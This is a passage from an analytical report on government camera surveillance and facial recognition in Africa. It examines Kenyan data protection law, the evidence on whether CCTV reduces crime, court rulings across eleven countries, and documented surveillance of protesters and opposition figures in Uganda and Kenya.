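The police may not need any of these grounds, because the act exempts processing that is "necessary for national security or public interest". Under Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations*, the national security exemption covers any processing by a national security organ to further its mandate. The constitution lists the police as one of these organs, alongside the army and the intelligence service, so the exemption covers even ordinary police work such as searching for a pickpocket.

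An organ that wants the exemption must still apply to a minister, who issues a certificate if the grounds are sufficient. The regulations do not involve a judge or the data commissioner in this decision. They also exempt "appropriate action" on suspected unlawful activity. That might cover an alert about a wanted man, but probably not the faces of the thousands of people who walked past the camera before him.

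Even with a certificate, the police must follow the act's principles on lawful processing, minimal collection, data quality and security. The certificate would exempt them from the act's other duties, including assessing risks in advance.

Without a certificate, the police must carry out that assessment before they start. Regulation 49 requires one for biometric data, linked datasets and large-scale monitoring of public areas, and Murkomen's plan involves all three. The researchers found that none of the 11 governments had assessed the human rights risks beforehand. Kenya's older network may therefore have fallen short of this standard too, though the police installed it before the act existed.

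An assessment is a modest safeguard. Under the regulations, it counts as approved if the commissioner does not respond within 60 days. The police may publish it but do not have to.

### The security case

The case for the cameras is stronger than the 2026 report's conclusions suggest. In 2013 the Somali armed group al-Shabaab killed 67 people at the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi, and Jili names that attack among the justifications for Kenya's surveillance. During a siege, live pictures can show commanders where the gunmen are and which exits are safe. Afterwards, recordings can help investigators find accomplices. *Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club* (Ngugi, 2026) notes that British investigators used CCTV to identify the London bombers of 2005. Such attacks are too rare for annual crime figures to show whether cameras help to stop them, and a government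 can reasonably act without waiting for statistical proof.

Cameras may also help with ordinary crime. Kenyan investigators now go through footage by hand and circulate pictures of suspects to the public, according to Olage, and Murkomen considers this slow and often ineffective. Critics of facial recognition tend to overlook that this method also harms privacy. Circulating a picture exposes a possibly innocent person to the whole country, whereas a search of identity records might show her name to only one officer.

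African governments also have fewer alternatives than rich ones. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) attributes purchases of Chinese systems to their price, their availability, and their supposed ability to make up for poor infrastructure and deal with local security threats. Cameras that let one officer watch ten junctions appeal to a city that cannot afford enough patrols.

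All this makes a good case for cameras at likely targets and for searching footage after a serious crime, but not for checking every passer-by against a national register. The immediate trigger for the June plan was also much less serious than terrorism. Ngugi reports that Murkomen cited pickpocketing, theft and juvenile gangs in central Nairobi.

### Whether the cameras reduce crime

Huawei made the clearest claim of success, stating that crime fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015 in the areas its technology covered. According to Jili, Kenyan police reports show much smaller reductions in Nairobi for the same years.

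These figures do not necessarily contradict each other, because Huawei counted only the areas with its equipment. Suppose that one fifth of Nairobi's crime took place in those areas and that nothing changed elsewhere. The fall for the whole city would then be

0.46 × 0.2 ≈ 9%.

The real share is unknown, so this shows only that both could be right. The greater weakness of Huawei's figure is that it compares one year with the next but doesn't compare the area with similar areas that had no cameras. Crime may have fallen for other reasons, such as extra patrols after Westgate, or moved a few streets away. Huawei also stood to gain from a favorable result.

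Reported crime rose in 2017 and 2018 in both Nairobi and Mombasa, the two cities with the surveillance technology. This does not prove that the cameras failed, because crime might have risen even more without them, and people may report more crimes if they expect the police to have footage.

Better studies exist for other parts of the world. In a 2019 systematic review of 40 years of research on CCTV, the criminologists Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras relative to comparable places without them. They found the largest and most consistent effects in car parks, and no significant effect on violent crime. Many of the studies came from Britain and the United States, where the police, the courts and the electricity supply differ from those in most of the 11 countries.

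The review gives good reason to think that cameras have some use, but it mostly covers ordinary cameras, which do not identify anyone automatically. If ordinary cameras can reduce theft, a government that wants to add facial recognition has to show what it would achieve beyond that, because a measure does not pass the necessity test if a less intrusive one would do.

The small number of prosecutions that CMS mentions counts against the idea that cameras routinely help to convict criminals, although court records may miss some of their uses. Detectives can use footage to get a name and find a witness or a stolen phone, which the prosecutor then uses in court without showing the video. Judging whether the number is low would also require knowing how many cases had usable footage.

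The 2026 report's lack of compelling evidence does not show that the systems have no benefit. To show that, researchers would have to compare enough similar districts with and without cameras over several years and find that any difference was too small to matter. Nobody appears to have done this in any of the 11 countries. Jili (2022) observes in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)* that Kenya has no way to audit the data and algorithms behind its systems, so nobody can prove their benefit without data from the systems themselves.

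A scientist who lacks evidence should suspend judgement, but a government that restricts a right has to justify the restriction. If Kenya installs facial recognition in six cities and cannot show that it prevents crime, this counts against the government in court, even if the cameras do prevent crime.

### Whether the intrusion is proportionate

Proportionality depends largely on how the police use the system. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner distinguishes three kinds of biometric matching, of which live facial recognition in public spaces is the riskiest. The other two are checking a person against their own record, as a phone does, and searching for someone among people who have enrolled. The regulator requires surveillance in public places to be demonstrably necessary and proportionate, and expects prominent signs on site and a public notice online.

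The size of the register matters for innocent people in particular. According to Jili, the government collected facial photographs and fingerprints from almost 40 million people for Huduma Namba, an earlier digital identity scheme. Under the simple NIST model for algorithms that compare faces one by one, keeping false alerts at 0.1% in a search of 40 million faces would require a false match rate of

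0.001 ÷ 40,000,000, or one in 40 billion comparisons.

The corresponding figure for London's watchlist of 18,000 faces was one in 18 million. The police could instead show an officer the closest candidates and let him choose, but every search would then treat every adult with an identity card as a possible suspect.

Murkomen offered one safeguard, that the cameras will be in public places and not in homes or hotels. This protects people in private spaces but not at a demonstration or outside a newspaper office. Ngugi asks more important questions about who holds the footage and for how long, who may see it and on whose authority, and whether foreign governments or companies can obtain it.

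People who suspect misuse can complain to the data commissioner, who must finish an investigation within 90 days. The act entitles them to compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and they can appeal to the High Court. But the largest fine the commissioner can impose is KSh5 million, 0.02% of the budget for the new cameras. Jili reported in 2022 that the public did not fully trust the office to hold the government to account, because it came under the information and communications ministry. A certificate from a minister could also exempt the cameras from most of the commissioner's powers.

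On this evidence, the plan to match street footage with national identity records probably fails the three-part test. The law behind it is too general, the government has not shown that ordinary cameras would be inadequate, and the scheme would cover millions of people who are not suspected of anything. The argument against conventional cameras at places such as shopping centres and government buildings is weaker. A court could well find those cameras necessary, though they would still need clear rules on access and deletion. Ngugi notes that nobody has yet tested state surveillance on this scale against Kenya's privacy framework.

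### What the courts have decided

Kenyan judges have stopped biometric systems before, including one the government had spent years on. In October 2021 the High Court quashed the decision to roll out Huduma cards because the government had not complied with the section of the Data Protection Act on impact assessments (Kenya Law, 2021). The same section would apply to facial recognition cameras unless the police had an exemption.

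Two rulings from 2025 also dealt with biometrics. In May, the High Court ruled against Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that collected people's biometric data with a special device, and held that unlawful processing of personal data breaches the right to privacy (Kenya Law, 2025). In November, the court considered a facial recognition system that the state broadcaster had imposed on its staff to record attendance. According to the Kenya Law report, the complaints included the lack of consent and of an impact assessment. The broadcaster conceded, and the court ordered it to destroy the data.

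Using ordinary cameras can also break Kenyan privacy law. In 2023 the High Court ruled against a woman whose security cameras violated her neighbour's privacy, according to Afriwise's *Kenya*. The data commissioner reached a similar decision in October 2025. Mondaq's *Your CCTV’s gaze must end at the boundary* reports that the commissioner rejected the camera owner's defence of legitimate purposes, because continuously filming an adjoining property is unauthorised processing even if unintentional. Both cases involved private land, so they do not settle what the police may film in the street.

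The state has done better when defending security powers. The High Court stopped a system for monitoring mobile devices, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision (Khamala, *Digital surveillance and big data*, 2024). In March 2026 the Court of Appeal also upheld surveillance powers in the 2018 cybercrime law. Bloggers, lawyers and journalists appealed to the Supreme Court in April (The Standard, *Rights groups move to Supreme Court over cyber law surveillance powers*, 2026). They object that the law forbids service providers to tell people about surveillance orders, and that nobody has to tell those people even after the investigation ends. These two cases concern phones and online data, but they suggest how Kenyan judges might weigh a security argument for cameras.

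The successful claimants all knew what they were challenging, because they could see the identity card scheme, the attendance machine or the neighbour's camera. Someone whose face the police have searched for in stored footage will usually never find out. That may help explain why, according to Creamer Media's *State surveillance* (2024), nobody was reported to have successfully sued the Kenyan government for surveilling individuals by late 2024. In March, *Petition filed over misuse of protesters’ data by government and telcos* (Walter, 2026) described a Law Society of Kenya petition over protesters' phone and location data. The petition could become the first such case to succeed, but it does not concern cameras.

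The dispute closest to the new plan is about Maisha Namba, the identity system that succeeded Huduma Namba. Two civil society groups, Haki na Sheria and Katiba Institute, challenged it in 2024, partly because the police would be among those with access to the database. Biometric Update's *Wide access to Kenya's digital ID database too risky* reports the groups' lawyers' argument that the authorities had not disclosed an adequate data protection plan or any data-sharing agreements. The High Court temporarily suspended the scheme while it considered the case. Linking the street cameras to identity records would strengthen the same objection, because the police could then use the photographs in those records to identify people in a crowd.

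### The other ten countries

Most of the other governments also have a general data protection law, but Wakabi told CIVICUS in April 2026 that none of the 11 countries has a legal framework that can balance security against fundamental rights. The table shows the legal position in 2025. "None reported" means that no known law specifically covers public cameras or facial recognition, which fits the researchers' finding that almost all the countries lack such a law.

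| Country | Data protection law | Rules on public cameras or facial recognition | Who supervises data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Law 18-07 of 2018 | A 2015 presidential decree on the national video surveillance system | A national authority attached to the presidency |
| Egypt | Law 151 of 2020 | None reported | A centre under the communications ministry |
| Mauritius | Data Protection Act 2017 | A code of practice for the Safe City cameras, but no statute | Data Protection Office |
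| Mozambique | No general law | None reported | No dedicated regulator |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act 2023 | None reported | Nigeria Data Protection Commission |
| Rwanda | Law 058/2021 | None reported | National Cyber Security Authority |
| Senegal | Law 2008-12 | None reported | Personal Data Protection Commission |
| Uganda | Data Protection and Privacy Act 2019 | None reported | An office inside the government's IT authority |
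| Zambia | Data Protection Act 2021 | A CCTV bill, at first reading in March 2025 | A commissioner inside a ministry |
| Zimbabwe | Cyber and Data Protection Act 2021 | None reported | The telecommunications regulator |

A data protection law helps little if it does not apply to the police. Egypt's law excludes data held by national security bodies, including the interior ministry, which runs the police. The regulators' independence is also doubtful in several countries. Zambia's regulator is part of a ministry and Uganda's is part of the government's IT authority, so their officials may find it hard to order the police to switch off cameras that the president publicly launched.

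Some constitutions are also better suited than others to a case about street cameras. Kenya's gives everyone a general right to privacy. The constitutions of Zambia and Mauritius mainly cover searches of people and their property and entry to their premises, so a claimant there would have to persuade a judge that facial recognition resembles a search.

A case from Mauritius has nevertheless led to an important ruling on biometric data. Maharajah Madhewoo, a citizen, objected to giving his fingerprints for a new identity card. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed the government to take fingerprints but not to store them in a central database. Madhewoo took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found in 2021 that keeping the fingerprints on the card violated Article 17 of the covenant, because Mauritius had not shown that it protected them adequately. The committee did not require him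 to prove that anyone had misused his fingerprints. The case did not involve cameras, but by the same reasoning a government that stores millions of face templates would have to explain how it protects them.

A surveillance law can itself fail the test. In 2004 Zimbabwe's Supreme Court struck down powers to intercept mail and telephone calls, after the Law Society of Zimbabwe argued that the powers were too vague and lacked safeguards against abuse. A law that let the police use facial recognition whenever they thought it useful would be open to the same objection.

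### Whether new laws would help

Jili warns that legislation often legitimises surveillance and criminalises ordinary citizens, which is a particular problem for the 2026 report's call for a new law in each country. A camera network without a proper legal basis fails the test immediately, so a claimant need not argue about crime figures. If parliament then passes a broad law that permits everything the police already do, the network becomes lawful and the claimant loses her best argument, though she has no more privacy than before.

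Recent African legislation gives him some support. *Surveillance Law in Africa*, a comparison of six countries, found that existing law was failing to protect privacy, partly because of new laws that expand state powers. In Kenya, regulations under the data protection law treat all data processing within the police's mandate as a matter of national security.

Zambia's CCTV bill could protect privacy or strengthen surveillance. According to the summary in ZambiaLII's *The Closed-Circuit Television Public Protection Bill No. 1 of 2025* (2025), it would require licences or authorisation for CCTV, protect the data and provide for oversight. It would also define the functions of a National Public Security Command Centre and set up a committee for it. If the committee consisted of security officials, the bill would mainly strengthen the institution that watches the cameras. Independent members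 with the power to inspect watchlists and order deletions would give Zambians a protection they now lack.

The Kenyan government published an Artificial Intelligence Bill in 2026 that would create an independent AI commissioner and stricter duties for high-risk systems, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). But Tech Policy Press' *What Kenya’s AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* points out that distributing a deepfake without consent would carry the same maximum penalty as deploying a prohibited system, KSh5 million and two years in prison. Someone who shares a satirical deepfake of a politician could therefore receive the same sentence as someone who deploys a mass surveillance network. This is close to Jili's fear that a law presented as regulation will end up punishing citizens.

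The reply is that people need a law to get any remedy. The Kenyan High Court could quash the Huduma card rollout because parliament had passed a Data Protection Act two years earlier that required an impact assessment. Where police have no duty to keep records, a person they identify by camera has to hope that judges will draw the inference that the European court drew for Glukhin. The absence of a law also does not stop the cameras. Nairobi's network had been running for about five years before Kenya had a data protection law, and a claimant who argues that a network has no legal basis still needs a judge willing to order it switched off.

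In 2022 Jili wrote that the collection and storage of data need rules, and he called for audits and access controls. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a law contains and who enforces it. A law takes away powers that the police now have if it requires them to get a judge's warrant before searching stored footage, log every search and delete footage early. A law that only authorises "smart policing" gives them a defence in court. Where parliament and the judges answer to the president, this kind of law is more likely to pass than the first.

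## Case reports from Uganda

Ugandan police have publicly said they used facial recognition to look for protesters, so Uganda is a good place to test the claim that governments use camera networks against their critics. The Ugandan record also includes allegations of hacked messages, tracked cars and beaten reporters, and much of it does not involve street cameras.

### The Huawei network

The government installed its first street cameras in Kampala and Entebbe in 2007, along the routes delegates to a Commonwealth summit would use. *Surveillance State* (2022), by the Ugandan digital rights group Unwanted Witness, traces the present network to a series of murders, including those of the senior police officer Felix Kaweesi and the member of parliament Ibrahim Abiriga. President Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, responded by ordering cameras for towns and highways across the country.

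Police recorded 4,497 homicides in 2018, nearly twice as many as five years earlier, and 202 kidnappings for ransom, according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). Detectives relied heavily on witness interviews, and a police spokesman hoped that CCTV footage would show who had committed a crime and which route they had taken. Parliament of Uganda's *Gov’t to borrow US$104 million for cameras* mentions money launderers and tax evaders, but not protesters, among the other targets listed in the finance minister's motion to parliament.

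The project needed $126.2 million, of which the government planned to borrow $104 million from Standard Chartered, a British bank, according to Nile Post's *Gov’t seeks to borrow 104 million dollars from Standard Chartered Bank*. This borrowing departs from the usual pattern of Chinese loans. A parliamentary committee warned that the loan was too expensive, but parliament approved it in April 2019. Members of parliament later told Unwanted Witness that they had never had access to the contract with Huawei.

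Counts of the cameras differ, partly because the police were still installing them. PML Daily's *Parliament approves UGX389b loan for CCTV cameras* (2019) gives 1,756 of a planned 3,233, with 446 dormant. By January 2022 Unwanted Witness reported that all 3,233 were working in greater Kampala and that the police had installed another 2,319 elsewhere. Only 740 of this second group fed pictures to the national command centre. Kisakye's figure of 1,800 is much lower than Unwanted Witness's count and probably out of date.

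Some of these cameras may not recognise faces. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* mentions only 20 facial recognition cameras in the second phase. If that is right, most cameras outside Kampala only record video, although police could still run software on the recordings. The same article describes a plan to link the system to tax, identity and immigration records, and mentions reports that police officers had sold personal data from the cameras to criminals. Such sales would violate privacy even if nobody used the cameras against the opposition.

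Opposition politicians expected from the start that the project would be used for political purposes. Ingrid Turinawe, a leader of the Forum for Democratic Change, called it "a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us". In August 2019 the police spokesman, Fred Enanga, confirmed that the cameras had facial recognition but denied that the force used Huawei's technology to monitor opposition figures (Boing Boing, 2019).

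### Bobi Wine's messages

Enanga was responding to an investigation by The Wall Street Journal (2019) into the hacking of private messages, rather than street cameras. In 2018 a cyber-surveillance unit at police headquarters wanted to read the messages of Bobi Wine (Robert Kyagulanyi), a pop star turned opposition politician. Senior security officials told the newspaper that the unit spent days trying to get into his WhatsApp and Skype accounts with spyware, but failed. It then asked Huawei technicians who worked in the same offices for help. According to one officer, they took two days and "helped us puncture through". The authorities got into a WhatsApp group named after Wine's band, stopped the street rallies he was planning, and arrested him and dozens of his supporters.

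The officials did not give their names. The reporters also read internal police documents that named the Huawei engineers, which supports the claim that the engineers worked with the unit. The evidence for the break-in itself seems to come mainly from the officials, and the newspaper did not report any forensic examination of Wine's phone. Still, the officials were describing their own side's spying on an elected politician and admitting that they had needed help, so they are less likely to have made the story up.

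Huawei said it had "never been engaged in 'hacking' activities" and that an internal investigation had cleared its employees. A Ugandan government spokesman confirmed that Huawei technicians were working with the police and intelligence agencies, declined to discuss interception, and denied that the government was targeting Wine. Uganda then denied the whole report, according to SecurityWeek. The reporters found no evidence that Huawei executives in China knew of the operation, or that anything particular to Huawei's network had made it possible. A government could presumably get the same help from another company's engineers.

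Kisakye, summarizing a later study, writes that the hacking led to mass arrests before and after the 2021 election, but the Journal had linked it only to arrests in 2018. The operation the officials described did not involve cameras.

### The arrests of November 2020

On 18 November 2020, two months before a general election, security forces arrested Wine, by then a presidential candidate, as he prepared for a rally in Luuka, eastern Uganda. Police said he had broken Covid-19 rules. Protests followed, and security forces killed 54 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *One Year Later, No Justice for Victims of Uganda’s Lethal Clampdown* (2021). Museveni later said that 32 of the dead were rioters.

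The police began going through footage at once. Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020) reported on 19 November that police would arrest people as soon as they had identified them from the videos. Within days the force tweeted that its commanders were working to identify "protesters and looters" using "widespread CCTV technology (both public and private), license plate readers and facial recognition". New Vision's *Police steps up operations over riots, looting* reproduces the tweet. Enanga said almost the same at a press briefing.

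The strongest evidence from Uganda comes from the police themselves, who named facial recognition and said they were looking for protesters as well as looters. They did not say how many people the software had identified, or whether it had led them to anyone who had only marched. They also mentioned private cameras, so some of the footage came from outside the Huawei network.

By then the police had arrested 836 people and charged 362 of them (43%), according to New Vision's *Over 800 held as police intensifies hunt for rioters*. Yahoo's *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020) reported that officials had confirmed the Huawei cameras helped find some of the 836. In December, The Observer's *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020) reported that police had arrested more than 1,000 people after tracking them with Huawei's facial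 recognition, which police had never said. The newspaper seems to have counted every arrest as a facial recognition match. It also quoted an anonymous Huawei official, who said the company had only supplied the technology and had no part in the crackdown.

#### The man with the hammer

The best-documented arrest is that of Benson Kasozi. During the protests, a group of men, one with a hammer, attacked a police officer, Consilata Kasule, as she cleared a barricade in central Kampala. Street cameras and bystanders' phones recorded the attack. Police studied the footage and had a team ready to arrest Kasozi, a suspect, when he reappeared. "Kasozi came to work and the system detected him," a police spokesman said in Daily Monitor's *How police tracked man with a hammer*.

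That sounds like a facial recognition alert triggered by a watchlist with Kasozi's face on it. But an operator who knew where he worked could also have spotted him on an ordinary camera, and the spokesman did not say which happened. The Independent's *Forty captured on CCTV cameras arrested for attacks on police officers* gives a slightly different account, in which Kasozi was among some 40 men police arrested in a single operation. The alleged hammer attacker, a motorcycle taxi rider named Emmanuel Simbwa, had stopped going to work when he heard that police were looking for him. Police found him because Kasozi, after a day in custody, led them to Simbwa's room.

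The clearest Ugandan example of attribution concerns a man whom police suspected of a violent crime. Most people would accept police using cameras to find him, and the case provides little evidence of how police treat peaceful critics. A student deciding whether to join the next march would have less reason to feel reassured, because the tweet mentioned protesters and looters in the same sentence.

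The admission could also help a Ugandan arrested that month who sued. Unlike Glukhin in Moscow, he could quote the police's own statement, but he would still have to show that they had used facial recognition on him.

### Number plates with trackers

Museveni also responded to the murders with electronic number plates. In July 2021 the government announced an agreement with a Russian company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, and in November 2023 it launched the Intelligent Transport Monitoring System. According to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda rights concerns over license plate tracking* (2023), every vehicle must carry a device with a SIM card that lets the police command centre track the vehicle in real time. Owners pay between about $13 and $190 for the new plates.

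A plate that reports through the mobile network would also show where a car went between cameras, such as whether a reporter's car stopped outside a source's house. Accounts of the hardware conflict. The Pulitzer Center describes an investigation by The Independent, a Ugandan magazine, which found that technicians embed radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips in the plates. These chips usually work only near a reader, so on their own they would show police which readers a car passed but not its full route. The plates may contain both an RFID chip and a mobile network connection.

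The government said the system was meant to reduce vehicle theft, improve road safety and identify criminals, according to JURIST's *HRW* (2023). The system helped recover more than 50 stolen vehicles and motorcycles in 2025, according to police figures reported by The Observer. Investigators also followed a car linked to the murder of a businessman, Anthony Mutinisa, and arrested two suspects.

Outsiders have found it hard to check the rest. A parliamentary committee concluded in May 2023 that nobody had adequately scrutinised the deal or the company. One of its members said the government had blocked a visit to Russia and had not explained how it would protect the data. That October the deputy speaker handed a second inquiry to a classified committee, whose report would go only to the speaker, the security minister and the president.

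Uganda began extending its number-plate tracking system to private vehicles on 6 January 2025, a year before the next election. Human Rights Watch asked the government to scrap the system because it gives the police power over everyone who drives. The group did not name any activist or journalist whom police had tracked through a plate, so political use of the plates is feared but unconfirmed.

### What Unwanted Witness reported in 2025

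In June 2025 Unwanted Witness (2025) launched a study of surveillance and spyware in Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, South Africa and Malawi. Its partners included the Open Society Foundations, which also funded the March 2026 report. The researchers reviewed documents and laws and interviewed people whom Daily Monitor's *Ugandans under State surveillance ahead of 2026 elections* (2025) describes only as stakeholders. The study is 42 pages long, an average of six per country, which leaves little room for evidence on individual cases.

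Its main finding on activists and journalists is widespread self-censorship, which it attributes to digital surveillance and restrictive laws such as the Computer Misuse Act. It also reports phishing attacks on civil society groups during their advocacy campaigns, suspected informers among their staff, and official demands for the names of donors and beneficiaries. KRC FM's *Targeted, tracked, and silenced* says some groups had moved their work online or avoided publicity to protect staff. These groups had several reasons to change how they worked, and cameras may not have been the main one.

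The study's most specific claim about cameras is that they are installed on all the roads to Wine's home, on routes to offices at Kavule, and at two other places linked to his activities. As in Mozambique, the cameras' purpose is an inference. Comparing camera coverage on the roads near Wine's home with coverage near other politicians' homes could test this inference. The passage also includes Wine's own interpretation of the surveillance, which suggests that he or his party supplied some of the information.

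Unwanted Witness also described cameras and spyware as a single system, in which footage "can pinpoint one's movements" before officers hack the person's phone. Kisakye presented this as established practice, but the original wording describes what is possible, and neither newspaper names anyone this happened to.

News coverage of the study often mentions Canary Mugume, an investigative journalist at NBS Television. Thieves took his phones twice, and he believes they targeted him. Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda’s expanding digital surveillance* reports that Apple also warned him that he might be the target of sophisticated spyware. The warning gives his suspicion some outside support but does not identify the attacker, and his case involves only phones.

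### The 2026 election

Before Uganda's 2026 election, activists feared that the government would use its surveillance tools against opposition figures and reporters, according to Sunrise's *Report Raises Alarm Over Uganda’s Expanding Digital Surveillance Ahead of 2026 Polls*. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) documents a violent year before the election. In February 2025, hooded officers beat and arrested Elias Nalukoola, an opposition candidate in a Kampala by-election, and on polling day in March, armed forces reportedly beat at least 18 journalists. Courts jailed two people over TikTok videos. In April, police arrested 11 activists who were trying to deliver a letter about an oil pipeline to a bank.

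Human Rights Watch does not mention a camera match in any of these cases. The officers could see the candidate, the reporters and the activists in front of them, and the TikTok users had published their videos. The organisation separately reports that the government kept installing cameras that year.

Ugandans voted in January 2026. When CIVICUS interviewed Wakabi three months later, he did not describe any incident from the election.

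### What the authorities admit and what courts have examined

| Episode | Tool | Target | Source | Official reply | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception, 2018 | Spyware | Bobi Wine | Unnamed officials and police documents, in The Wall Street Journal | Uganda and Huawei denied it | Reported by witnesses, with some support from records |
| Search for suspects, November 2020 | Cameras, plate readers, facial recognition | "Protesters and looters" | Police statements | Police announced it | Acknowledged |
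| Arrest of Benson Kasozi, 2020 | Cameras, possibly facial recognition | Suspect in an assault | Police spokesmen | Police announced it | Cameras acknowledged, facial recognition inferred |
| Digital plates, from 2023 | Vehicle tracking | All vehicles | Government and Human Rights Watch | The aim is to fight crime and improve road safety | Tracking acknowledged, use against critics feared |
| Cameras near opposition sites | Street cameras | Bobi Wine and visitors | Unwanted Witness | None reported | Locations reported by witnesses, purpose inferred |
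| Canary Mugume's phones | Theft, suspected spyware | A journalist | Mugume and a warning from Apple | None reported | Reported by a witness, state role inferred |

Police intended to use camera footage as evidence against Simbwa. Daily Monitor's *Suspected attacker of a police officer remanded* describes his first court appearance, on a charge of aggravated robbery. He did not enter a plea, because only the High Court can try that offence, and the magistrate sent him to prison to await the next hearing. None of these reports on the November arrests describes a judge examining the footage or a facial recognition match.

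Ugandan courts deal with video in ordinary criminal cases. EGAP's *Effect of Police Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Urban Crime and Violence* reports that police cameras have helped investigate and prosecute some cases in Kampala. Daily Monitor's *DPP ordered to avail raw data of CCTV footage mobile phones* reports that in one murder trial, the High Court ordered prosecutors to give the defence the raw data from CCTV and mobile phones that police had taken from the dead man's home. The judge said the prosecution had a duty to disclose relevant scientific material. By the same reasoning, a protester whom police identified by software could ask for the original footage, the similarity score and the list of other candidates.

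Military courts have sent at least 44 civilians to prison, mostly opposition supporters arrested around the 2021 election, according to Human Rights Watch. The Supreme Court ruled military trials of civilians unconstitutional in January 2025, but in June President Museveni signed a law that allows them again.

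## Case reports from Kenya

Evidence of surveillance is more complete in Kenya than in Uganda because Kenyan activists have gone to court and let independent researchers examine their phones. Nearly all of this evidence concerns phones and social media, although Nairobi's biggest protests took place in the district with the most police cameras.

### The cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa

In 2014, the year after the Westgate attack, the government contracted Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, to build a surveillance system for Nairobi and Mombasa. Safaricom worked with Huawei, and Coda Story calls the result Huawei's first "Safe City" project in Africa. The cameras in central Nairobi send live pictures over a wireless network to the command centre at police headquarters, according to the Africa-China Reporting Project. *Safe city systems to support smart city development in Africa*,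 published by Engineering News, reported that police have also used the system to gather video evidence and track number plates. Safaricom holds the phone records of nearly two thirds of Kenya's mobile subscribers, so an accusation against the company may concern those records rather than the cameras.

### Amnesty's investigation of the Gen Z protests

In June 2024 young Kenyans began protesting against a Finance Bill that would have raised taxes on food, transport and other essentials. They organised largely on TikTok and X, without formal leaders, and the protests spread to 44 of the country's 47 counties. On 25 June protesters entered parliament, and security forces shot several people dead. Thousands marched again in June 2025, partly in anger at the death of the blogger Albert Ojwang in police custody.

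Amnesty International's *This fear, everyone is feeling it* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the state responded. Amnesty estimates that since June 2024 security forces have killed 128 people, arbitrarily arrested at least 3,000 and forcibly disappeared 83. In an enforced disappearance, state agents seize someone and then deny holding them or conceal where they are. Kenya's national human rights commission counted 82 disappearances between June and December 2024. Amnesty's figure for 2024 alone was also 83, so either the disappearances stopped after 2024 or its total leaves out those from 2025.

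Amnesty's researchers worked from December 2024 to October 2025. They held interviews and focus groups with 31 activists aged 18 to 28 and spoke to seven older ones, meeting many of them in Nairobi, Mombasa and Kisumu in March 2025. They also analysed posts on X and interviewed journalists, digital rights groups and a man who ran paid propaganda campaigns. All 31 young activists had taken part in the 2024 protests, so the interviews cannot show how many other people stayed at home out of fear.

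#### Threats and smear campaigns

Nine of the 31 people received violent threats in direct messages during the 2024 protests. Someone sent Mariam, a 27-year-old in Mombasa, her child's name, age and class, and the number plate of the school bus. Five activists received threatening phone calls that June and July, and three of them left home for days or weeks. Two people received calls warning them that they might disappear, and both later did.

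In April 2025 a group of accounts on X attacked Hanifa Adan, who had raised money for injured protesters, after she appeared in *Blood Parliament*, a BBC documentary about the shootings at parliament. Their posts under the hashtag #ToxicActivists drew more than 360,000 views. A propagandist whom Amnesty calls John said he belonged to a network of about 20 people who spread messages chosen by a government contact. They could publish up to 3,000 posts in a morning, and a campaign cost $190 to $390 a day.

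In Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests*, secretary general Agnès Callamard said the research "proves" that state-sponsored trolls drive these campaigns. The full report more cautiously describes the accounts that attacked Adan as "suspected state-sponsored trolls". The posts show that the accounts were working together, but John's testimony is better evidence of who paid.

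All the young activists said they had changed what they posted online. Some avoided certain subjects, and one left Instagram. A 23-year-old commentator said fewer people were coming to protests because abductions had frightened them. These are chilling effects, and Amnesty's evidence for them is more detailed than the general statements Roberts and Wakabi made about the 11 countries. But the activists were afraid of online abuse and abduction, and Amnesty quotes none of them saying they stayed away from protests because of cameras.

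#### Enforced disappearances

Joshua Okayo, a student leader, said that men forced him into a car outside his home on 26 June 2024 and held him for two days. He said they beat and strangled him between asking who was paying for the protests. In August, abductors took Aslam Longton, a protest leader in the town of Kitengela, and his brother Jamil, and held them for about a month. Aslam said his captors also asked who was paying for the protests. Bernard Kavuli, a student, swore in an affidavit that men seized him on 22 December, held him for more than two weeks and repeatedly asked about his posts on X.

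There is strong evidence that state agents carried out at least some of these abductions. Justin Muturi was attorney general when his son disappeared in June 2024. He later said that President William Ruto had called the head of the National Intelligence Service, confirmed that the service was holding the young man and ordered his release. In his New Year address for 2025, Ruto admitted that security officers had carried out "excessive and extrajudicial actions".

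It is much less clear how the abductors found people. They found Okayo outside his home. A local security official had already warned Jamil Longton that his brother should stop protesting, so the authorities in Kitengela evidently knew who the brothers were. Officers with local knowledge or an informer could have found all three men without electronic tracking.

### Whether Safaricom helped police find protesters

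Many of the activists believed that Safaricom had helped undercover police units track and abduct protesters, but few could say how they knew. "We were told that Safaricom was involved, maybe they track you," said one participant in a Nairobi focus group. Two others had noticed redirected calls or strange network problems, which can have innocent causes.

Kavuli stated in his affidavit that he received suspicious calls shortly before the men seized him. Amnesty suggests that his captors may have rung him to generate location data. A call can create a new record of which mast a phone is using, but the captors would still have needed access to the operator's records or tracking equipment of their own.

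Amnesty treats the tracking as an allegation and argues that protesters' belief in it does harm whether or not it is true. Some protesters avoided Safaricom, and others switched to basic keypad phones. The switch probably made them less safe, because basic phones still connect to masts that reveal the user's location and usually cannot send encrypted messages.

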